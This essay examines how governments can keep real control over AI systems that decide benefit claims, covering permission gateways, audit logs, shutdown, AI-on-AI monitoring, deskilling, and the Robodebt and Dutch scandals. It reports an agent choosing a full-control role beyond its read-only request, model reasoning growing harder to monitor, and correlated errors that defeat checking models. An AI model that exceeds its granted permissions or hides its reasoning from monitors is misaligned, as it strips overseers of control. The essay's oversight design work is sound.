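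Notice can also come too late. Colorado gives organisations 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain the technology's role. If the agency's claimants had a month to appeal, a notice on the last permitted day would leave them almost no time. SB 947 requires notice only after an employer has used the system. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required notice to workers beforehand.

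Military rules show how much can depend on an adjective. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require someone to approve each strike, so a commander's judgment in deploying the weapon may sometimes be enough. Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". In the philosophical version that Crick cites, the weapon must also keep responding to the relevant human reasons, which seems to rule out one that keeps attacking after civilians have entered the area. Under the directive's looser standard, a director who approved the agency's system once might have exercised appropriate judgment over every refusal that followed.

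### Regulating results instead

Requiring a person to read every refusal would take 15,000 hours a year, nearly all the time the agency's ten officials have, and cost £450,000 a year. Claimants are worse off if reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct. Rules that discourage automation can also prevent savings. The ICO cites the UK Department for Work and Pensions' own forecast that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Even a fraction of that would pay for many officials.

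Alternatively, the law could limit the share of decisions that are wrong and let the agency choose how to meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% of refusals. Each year an outside auditor decides 1,000 randomly chosen refusals afresh, and the agency fails if the auditor finds 16 or more mistakes. The audit takes 500 hours and costs £15,000. If 2% of refusals are wrong, the agency will fail about 85% of the time. If exactly 1% are wrong, it will fail about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. Adding a token reviewer can't help the agency pass. EU law already includes a weak version of this idea, because the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must require measures to minimise errors.

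A limit on errors doesn't help the person who is one of the permitted 1%. It can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. If 150 refused claimants have the same rare condition, about five of them will be in the auditor's sample, too few to reveal that the system wrongly refused a fifth of the 150. And it can't be applied to judgments about hardship, which have no agreed right answer.

A legislature could set a limit on an agency's errors, pay for an auditor, and give everyone refused a benefit the right to a new decision by an official who has the full file and enough time to read it. If that right applied to every refusal, whether made by a person or a machine, claimants wouldn't have to prove that a machine had decided, and the agency couldn't avoid the new decision by hiring someone to sign the machine's refusals.

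## Building systems that officials can inspect, limit and stop

Officials' legal right to change a refusal or stop an AI system is useless if the software gives them no way to do it. For example, the benefits agency's system counted a one-off payment as monthly income for the claimant with £2,000 a year at stake. Whether an official can help her depends on how the agency has connected the system to its records, letters and payments.

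The safest connection is through a gateway, a program that the agency runs itself and that handles every request from the AI system. To open a payslip or send a letter, the system has to send a request to the gateway, which checks the system's permissions, records the request and either carries it out or rejects it.

### One claim, from arrival to appeal

| Stage | What an official can see | What an official can change or halt |
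|---|---|---|
| The claim arrives and the gateway lets the system open the file | Which documents the system may read | Withdraw access and decide the claim by hand |
| The system takes her income from a payslip | The figure, marked on the payslip | Correct the figure |
| The system drafts a refusal | The rule and the calculation | Replace the decision |
| A second system checks the draft | Any disagreement between the two | Take over the claim |
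| The gateway holds the day's refusals until 5 p.m. | How many there are, and why | Hold one letter, all refusals based on income, or everything |
| The letter goes out | The letter and the full record | Reopen the claim, though nobody can unsend the letter |
| She challenges the refusal, or officials pick it for a random check | Her explanation as well as the file | Reverse the decision and search for similar cases |

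Officials can realistically intervene only while the agency has the claim on hold, or after it has sent the letter. They can in principle step in at any stage, but the machine reads a file every 36 seconds, so nobody will be watching when it reads the payslip.

Holding refusals until 5 p.m. makes sudden failures easy to catch. If an update made the system refuse everyone, about 400 refusals would be waiting instead of the usual 120. The payslip error would add only about 12. Chance alone produces a rise that large about one day in ten, so someone still has to read files to find the error.

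### Permissions that match the mandate

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope both in tests and in real use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mild example from inside the company, which makes the AI programming tool Claude Code. Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account, but an automated check blocked it.

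The gateway has to enforce the limits, because an instruction to stay within the mandate would not have been enough. Each permission should name the part of the legal mandate it comes from, the claim it covers and the date it expires. Once the agency has decided a claim, for example, the gateway stops the system from opening the file, whatever reason the request includes. Someone has to translate the mandate into permissions and update them when the law changes. The AI system must have no access to the gateway's settings.

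Permissions usually fail because people widen them to save time. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. An official who has to approve the same exception forty times a day will probably ask for a permanent one. The agency could let every exception lapse after a month unless the director renews it, and could bar some actions altogether, such as changing who qualifies for a benefit.

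### Records that outsiders can check

For each decision, the agency should be able to show what the system read, which version and instructions it used, what it proposed and who changed the result. The gateway should write this record, because a system that keeps its own log might leave things out. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone edits an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. If the agency sends the newest code to the appeals tribunal every evening, the tribunal can later tell whether anyone has rewritten the earlier entries, without holding any claimant's data. An auditor also needs the right to read the records and to run the same file through the same version again.

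A supplier's records are no substitute for the government's own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent, or see any human review afterwards. A supplier in this position could see thousands of requests about payslips without knowing which ones ended in a refusal.

Even a complete record can mislead auditors who rely on the model's written reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The record of what the system read and did is therefore better evidence.

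### Releasing a new version, undoing it and stopping it

In a staged release, the new version first drafts decisions that nobody uses, then decides a small share of real claims. The agency increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new version gets 3% of claims wrong. If it decides every claim in its first week, the agency's random check of 100 files will probably reveal the problem, but only after about 60 people have received a wrong decision. If it decides only 100 claims and officials read all of them, they are just as likely to find an error, and only about three people are affected. Both checks take 50 hours, though with the small release nobody checks the old version that week. A small release can also miss rare problems. An error that affects one claim in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100.

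To roll back to the previous version, the agency needs the old model, its instructions and its connections to other software, all in working order. It also has to keep benefit rates and income limits in a separate file that both versions read. Otherwise, rolling back in May to a version from March could restore an income limit that the legislature changed in April.

Rollback doesn't undo what the system has already done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions are irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. The agency sends 30,000 refusal letters a year, so irreversible actions are a routine part of its work, which is another reason to hold letters for a few hours before sending them.

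The agency stops the system by closing the gateway, so the system can no longer read files, send letters or change payments. This works without the supplier's help or the model's cooperation. The director and the tribunal must both be able to close the gateway, and a deputy should be available when the director is away. Payments to existing claimants must run on separate software so that they continue when the system is stopped. Stopping the system achieves little if the agency has no staff who can work without it.

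Some stops can be automatic. Claude Code's new default mode goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The gateway could enforce the agency's 33% limit on the weekly refusal rate in the same way.

### Using AI to check AI

Officials can't read every file, so they will need AI to help them supervise AI. One way is to have AI break a decision into parts that a person can check quickly. Suppose a system refuses a woman's benefit claim because her income is over the limit. The refusal depends on whether the payslip is hers, whether the payment recurs every month and whether her total income exceeds the limit. With the payslip on the screen, an official might see in a minute that the payment was a one-off, whereas reading the whole file would take half an hour. This method fails if the mistake isn't in any of the parts,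 for instance because the system never opened a second payslip.

Too many small questions can also make people careless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. These figures suggest that people give plans more thought. They don't prove that people are better at spotting danger in a plan, since users may reject plans because they want something different.

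A second model can also review the first one's work. Anthropic compared such a check with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what they were measuring. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after fifty requests.

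The published totals are enough to work out how often the two missed the same command.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the automated check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

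Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. The company also doesn't report the experiment's false alarm rate, so it's unclear whether the check removes more errors than it adds. In real use, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. But these figures cover only sessions that the company had already flagged as worrying. A model graded the sessions, and users chose which mode to use.

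Two models can be even more alike than a person and a model. If they were trained on similar text and are given the same payslip, both may treat the one-off payment as monthly income. The second model then approves the refusal, which looks to the official like independent confirmation. An agency that sends officials only the cases where the models disagree will miss errors that both models make, so its random checks must include cases where they agree.

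The agency can also make shared errors less likely by giving the checking system different evidence. If that system reads the employer's report to the tax office instead of the payslip, it has a fair chance of detecting that the extra payment came only once. Using another supplier's model for checking also helps, if the two products aren't built on the same underlying model. The drafting and checking systems should have separate permissions so that neither can change the other's settings. The checking system should be able to hold a refusal for an official but not issue one.

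Officials also have to test any AI they use to check other AI. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in agents' actions. The researchers examined a sample themselves and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but that it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. Errors like that would make an agency's supervision look better than it is. How well AI can govern AI is still an open question, which Anthropic (2026) included in its May research agenda.

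### How people supervise agents in practice

The best evidence on everyday supervision comes from the same Anthropic study of agent autonomy, which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it 750 times, this rose to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the tool starts until it stops.)

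Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. New users also started with a default setting that required them to approve every action, so part of the change comes from people adjusting their settings.

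People supervised complex work less closely. They were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The tool partly made up for this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A benefits system could similarly ask an official whether a payment is regular when the payslip doesn't make this clear. Asking wouldn't have prevented the payslip error if the system was confident in its wrong answer.

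Based on these findings, Anthropic argues that rules should require only that people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, not that a person approve every action. The company would benefit from such rules, but its argument fits the evidence that repeated approvals become automatic. The argument applies less well to the agency, because an official may need half an hour to discover that a refusal is wrong, whereas a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

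Supervision also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, points out that someone who understands each agent may still not understand an organisation of many agents working quickly at specialised tasks. The talk suggests measuring how supervision changes with the agents' speed and number. The agency could do this by planting known errors in test files and increasing the number of files per official until officials begin to miss the errors.

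Suppliers can change how people supervise a system by changing a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used the automated check instead of asking for approval, unless the user or an administrator had fixed another setting. An agency should fix its own settings before using such a system.

### Rules for refusing orders

When software replaces officials who could refuse unlawful orders, a government loses a restraint that some developers now try to build into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic aims for when it trains Claude. It notes that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It tells Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse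 to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic makes the request.

Suppose a minister orders an agency to refuse every claim from a district that voted for the opposition. If ten officials process the claims, all of them would have to comply, and any of them could refuse or warn a journalist. An AI system processing the claims could carry out the order the same day if it had no rule against such orders.

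The constitution says Claude may decline an order as a conscientious objector would, but should not lie, sabotage the work or try to prevent its legitimate overseers from stopping it. This distinction makes sense for government because an official can still decide the claims and answer for them if the system refuses, whereas nobody could correct its mistakes if it resisted being stopped.

Most cases are less clear than the minister's order. The constitution absolutely forbids helping with the most extreme attempts to seize power, and otherwise leaves Claude to judge whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold those in power to account, and whether they act openly. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may lack context, be unable to verify what it is told, or repeat a mistake across many conversations. They therefore prefer that it raise a concern or decline a task rather than do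 something more drastic. They also warn that because training is imperfect, Claude may not behave as they intend.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind and singles out its treatment of conscientious objection. In a comment for the University of Oxford, *In Claude We Trust?*, Shany (2026) regrets that the constitution doesn't name human rights explicitly. Naming them would let claimants point to a published standard instead of relying on the company's idea of good judgment.

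A government might accept software that refuses unlawful orders but object to software that refuses lawful ones. Claude's constitution goes beyond the law by saying that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on any legal requirement. This could be a useful safeguard, since a government seeking too much power may change the law first. The objection is that voters can remove a minister but have no say over a company's view of legitimacy.

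A narrower rule would suit the agency better. The system would refuse only orders that appear to break the law, report each refusal to the tribunal, and leave the decision to an official until the tribunal has ruled. If the system wrongly refused to process one claim in 1,000, officials would have to decide 100 extra claims a year, which would take 50 hours. That is little extra work for a rule that might stop an unlawful order affecting thousands of people.

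### Who can change the rules

Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say when those who instruct Claude disagree about safety. The company expects to revise the document, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An agency that buys a government version would need to ask which rules apply to that version. If the agency relies on those rules to restrain its own minister, a private company can change that restraint.

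This was already in dispute in 2026. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on how the US government could use its models, because of concerns that included mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In August, a federal judge in California found that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

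In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might alter Claude's design to prevent authorised uses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any supplier that trains and maintains its own model.

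The ruling may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before.

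Governments can also use contracts to set their own rules for the AI systems they buy. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed a clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. The clause would have barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It would also have overridden the supplier's terms of sale, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). A new draft in June pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

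Allowing a system to be used for "any lawful purpose" favors the officials who want to use it, because they usually decide first what is lawful, and a court may not rule until much later. Giving the supplier control of the rules lets a company limit what an elected government does, but the rules can't restrain a minister who controls them.

The benefits agency could avoid both by dividing control. The contract would fix the model version and the rules for refusing orders, and any change would need the consent of both the agency and the tribunal. Before agreeing, the tribunal could test the new version on a private set of lawful and unlawful orders. The supplier could still withdraw the model altogether.

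## Keeping the ability to take work back, and testing whether control is real

The benefits agency's director can close the gateway and stop the AI system within minutes, but someone will still have to decide the about 400 new claims that arrive that day. The agency's ten officials have no spare time. Stopping the system would at first free only the 3,000 hours a year they spend checking and testing it, enough to decide 6,000 of the year's 92,000 routine claims. This gives the director a strong reason to leave a faulty system running.

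The right to withdraw a delegation is therefore of little use without fallback capacity. Agencies usually lose that capacity through small savings that cause no trouble while the system works, rather than by deciding to give it up.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

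The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and their workload changed during it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it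 a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already lost some skill. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not fall.

Later studies have not found the same effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the study team included developers of the AI system.

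*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 doctors in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller fall. The two studies also counted different growths.

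Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. It's therefore too early to treat deskilling as established, even in colonoscopy.

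A temporary loss of skill would be only partly reassuring for the agency, because the backlog would build up while officials got back into practice. The doctors also kept doing every examination themselves, and none of these studies tested people who had stopped doing the task, such as an official who hasn't decided an ordinary claim for three years.

### Junior posts, records and data

Officials learn to judge difficult claims by first deciding easy ones. Once a system handles the easy claims, the agency has little reason to hire beginners. If a tenth of its officials leave each year and nobody replaces them, about six in ten remain after five years, and the agency has trained no successors. Hiring two trainees to decide ordinary claims without the system's drafts would help prevent this and would cost £96,000 a year in pay.

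Records can become useless to people even if the agency never deletes any. Suppose the agency stops asking for payslips and lets the system read claimants' bank accounts instead. The system can add up 2,000 transactions in seconds, but an official can't do it in half an hour. The agency could still ask for a payslip when income decides the result. It should also make sure an official can follow every file using only the documents and a screen.

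The supplier may also hold material the agency needs, such as the instructions that tell the system how to apply each rule, officials' past corrections, and the links between old and new claims. A contract that gives the agency ownership of this data doesn't help much if only the supplier's software can open it. The agency should receive a full copy every month and regularly try to decide claims from that copy without the supplier's help.

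### Cutting staff before counting skills

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, has cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, according to Savage Minds, while automating more of its work. GSA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* reports that the agency had effectively automated 49% of its operational processes in the 2025 financial year, and sets targets of 60% for 2026 and 70% for 2027. GSA's efficiency playbook also sets a target of shifting a total of one million hours from low-value to high-value work over 2026 and 2027, though Savage Minds describes this as an annual target. At 1,600 hours per person per year, the two-year total is the work of about 310 people.

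GSA has since claimed to have saved about 900,000 hours. According to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use*, only about 400,000 of those came from automation, and the rest came from processes that employees had reported as needing improvement. These are the agency's own counts, and they don't show whether anyone could still do the work by hand.

The order in which GSA acted matters more than the size of the target. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that GSA's buildings service "reduced staff first and then assessed workforce gaps retroactively" (Government Executive, 2026). Staff at one agency that depends on GSA no longer knew whom to contact, and another had to extend project timelines because fewer people were left to estimate costs. These problems came from the staff cuts, not from a failure of AI. But an agency that learns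 only afterwards which skills it has lost can't know which work it could take back.

GSA acknowledges in its plan that poor oversight and a mismatch between staff and work could cancel the benefits of automation, and it promises an agency-wide analysis of workforce gaps. Yet none of the plan's performance indicators measures whether staff could do the automated work if a system failed. A rise from 49% to 70% would count as success even if the agency could no longer do that work itself.

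### What fallback capacity is worth

The benefits agency would need about 27 more officials to decide all the routine claims by hand. It could train staff from other departments and have each of them decide claims for a few weeks a year, rather than employ 27 more people all year. Suppose this reserve, with the software and records it needs, costs £3 million a year for the two years of the supplier's contract. A serious defect, including the harm to claimants, would cost £100 million without fallback capacity and £20 million with it.

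The agency then spends £6 million to save £80 million if the defect occurs. If p is the chance of a serious defect during the two years, fallback capacity pays when

80p > 6, or p > 7.5%

That is about 3.8% a year. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the reserve is to work. If it has only an even chance of coping, the expected saving is £40 million and the threshold doubles to 15%. A reserve that worked just as well but cost only £1 million a year would be worth having at 2.5%.

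The agency will struggle to estimate p. If ten similar agencies had each run such a system for two years, and one had suffered a serious defect, the best estimate would be 10%. But the 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to about 45%, so the decision would still rest largely on judgement. A director is badly placed to make that decision. Cutting the reserve saves £3 million from this year's budget, while claimants bear most of the harm from a defect, and a later director may have to deal with it. The legislature should therefore fund the reserve separately, so that a director can't spend the money on something else.

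The calculation also assumes that someone stops the system soon after the defect appears. If the people in charge refuse to acknowledge the defect, fallback capacity can't limit the damage.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services devised it, and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

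The software compared the income people had reported to the benefits office with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered the whole year, so the scheme divided them by 26. Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits. The agency's payslip error also comes from treating irregular income as regular.

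Officials used to investigate a mismatch, and could ask an employer for records, before the department claimed a debt. Robodebt removed that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The letters didn't explain how the debt had arisen and sometimes gave no phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. Checking each one for half an hour would have taken about 325 full-time officials. The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

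The department also lacked the capacity to correct mistakes. When large numbers of people asked for help, it hired short-term staff who, according to Community Legal Centres Australia, lacked the necessary expertise. It did not have enough officials to investigate 20,000 mismatches a week.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with benefits law, but the proposal ministers approved did not mention this. Recipients and journalists publicised wrong debts from late 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the scheme in 2017. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government still continued the scheme until November 2019, almost three years after heavy public criticism began, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview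 by Australia's financial regulator.

The department was able to carry on after each warning. It did not appeal against the tribunal's rulings, which were unpublished and not binding in other cases. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version. When one recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled it before the court could decide. The scheme ended only after a second recipient sued and the government conceded. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, thought it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal, and how far public servants had gone to please ministers who wanted savings.

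In all, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Conversation credits the eventual remedy to activists, journalists, political scrutiny and legal aid, all outside the department.

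### When officials stay involved

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that keeping officials in the process was not enough to make human control real. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay years of benefits, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. For part of that time, software scored applications for risk and selected which ones officials would examine. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then reviewed the selected applications, but the software didn't show them why it had selected each one.

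Much of the harm came from a policy that people had made. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the full amount even for a small mistake, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials who saw that a demand was out of proportion had little power to reduce it. An internal legal adviser wrote in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her memo changed nothing for years. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

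Australia stopped having officials investigate cases. The Netherlands kept its officials but didn't tell them why a person was under suspicion, and gave them no discretion in applying the rule. In both countries, government lawyers identified the problem, but their advice didn't reach anyone willing to act on it. An agency that wants to know whether its control is real has to test both whether its officials notice mistakes and what happens after someone raises a warning.

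### An audit of real control

The Royal Commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government, according to IDM. Such a body could test the benefits agency in five ways, each of which can produce a misleadingly good result.

| Measure | What the auditor does | What a reassuring result may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Puts known mistakes into drafts and counts how many officials catch | The mistakes were easy, or officials recognised the test |
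| Drills | Has officials decide claims without the system | They had time to prepare, or it lasted too short a time for a backlog to build up |
| Success rate of appeals | Counts how many challenged decisions officials change | People with good cases never appealed, or reviewers didn't look properly |
| Reasons for overrides | Reads why officials departed from drafts | Officials chose whatever reason was quickest to enter |
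| Decisions that leaders reversed | Lists warnings and what the director did about them | Leaders reversed trivial decisions and left the important ones alone |

*Planted errors* give the most direct evidence, but small tests are imprecise. If officials catch 18 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12

The true rate is probably between 18% and 42%. If officials catch 12 of 60 the following year, the measured rate will have fallen by 10 points, or a third. That drop could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two such tests is about 15 points.

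Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 planted errors a year. If the auditor put them among the 5,000 files that officials check each year, about 7% of the files would contain a mistake, instead of the usual 1%. Officials would probably become more suspicious, so the more precise result would not reflect how they normally work. It may be better to plant 60 errors a year and combine several years' results, as long as neither the system nor the officials' work has changed much.

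A single catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. Officials might catch 15 of 20 arithmetic mistakes but only 3 of 40 misread documents, which also comes to 18 of 60. The auditor should report the catch rate for each kind of error, and count how many correct drafts officials change by mistake. The gateway must hold every planted file so that no claimant receives a false refusal.

A drill should cut officials off from the system without notice and leave them only the documents, data and software that the agency controls. In a seven-hour day, ten officials can decide about 140 claims at their normal speed, against the 400 that arrive. If they manage only 60, the agency has less fallback capacity than expected from its staff numbers, and the auditor can find out whether the cause is lost skill, unreadable records or missing data. To avoid delaying payments, the system can keep working in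 the background, with its results hidden until the end of the day. A good result shows only that officials can cope for a day. A longer annual drill that includes the reserve staff would show whether officials could keep going for longer.

*Appeals* can mislead the auditor even if reviewers make no mistakes. Careful reviewers would change 7.5% of the refusals that claimants ask the agency to reopen. If an unclear letter cut requests by two-thirds among rightly and wrongly refused claimants alike, the success rate would still be 7.5%, but 300 more people would lose money they were owed. The auditor therefore needs the number of appeals and a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. Cases that the agency settles before a ruling should count as successful appeals. Otherwise the agency could improve its record by giving way whenever it was about to lose, as Australia's department did.

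*Officials' reasons for overrides* can reveal a defect early. If 40 officials' notes in one month mention a one-off payment, the agency has found the payslip error without waiting for its random checks. Free text is more useful here than a menu of standard reasons, which would make responses easy to count but put all 40 under "income incorrect". AI can group the free-text notes. The number of overrides alone can't show whether officials read the drafts.

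The decisions that leaders reverse show whether warnings have any effect. The agency should record each serious warning, who gave it, when it reached the director, and what the director decided and why. A year without reversals might mean only that the system worked well, so the auditor should read the warnings that the director rejected. A long delay between a warning and a decision is harder to excuse. The auditor can also test for delays by having an official report a planted defect through the usual channels, then timing how long the report takes to reach someone with the power to stop the system.

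## Keeping governments dependent on their citizens

Robodebt ended because people outside the department could sue, publish and put pressure on ministers. An auditor or a tribunal can correct the benefits agency only while the rest of the state still answers to its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens everywhere at once. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power.

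### Why governments serve their citizens

The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also because the systems need their work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
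5. The systems affect each other, so a loss in one can spread. A company that replaces its staff can spend the profits on lobbying against rules for AI.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or change outcomes, perhaps permanently. In the worst case they could not secure what they need to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mainly on the influence citizens have because the state needs them. They think people underestimate this influence because no society has ever been without it. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

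This can't be the whole explanation. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies try hard to please them. The benefits agency also pays people who will never be able to work. Votes evidently give people some influence on their own, as long as governments respect the results. It is harder to say what would make a government keep respecting election results once it could manage without the voters.

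### Taxes, force and law

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion from taxes on people's earnings and spending, and £20 billion from taxes on company profits. A policy that cuts people's earnings and spending by a tenth costs it £8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Years later it raises £200 billion, with five AI companies paying £38 billion each and people paying only £10 billion in total. The same policy would now cost it 0.5% of its revenue, while losing one company would cost it 19%, so a minister worried about the budget would listen to the companies more than to the public.

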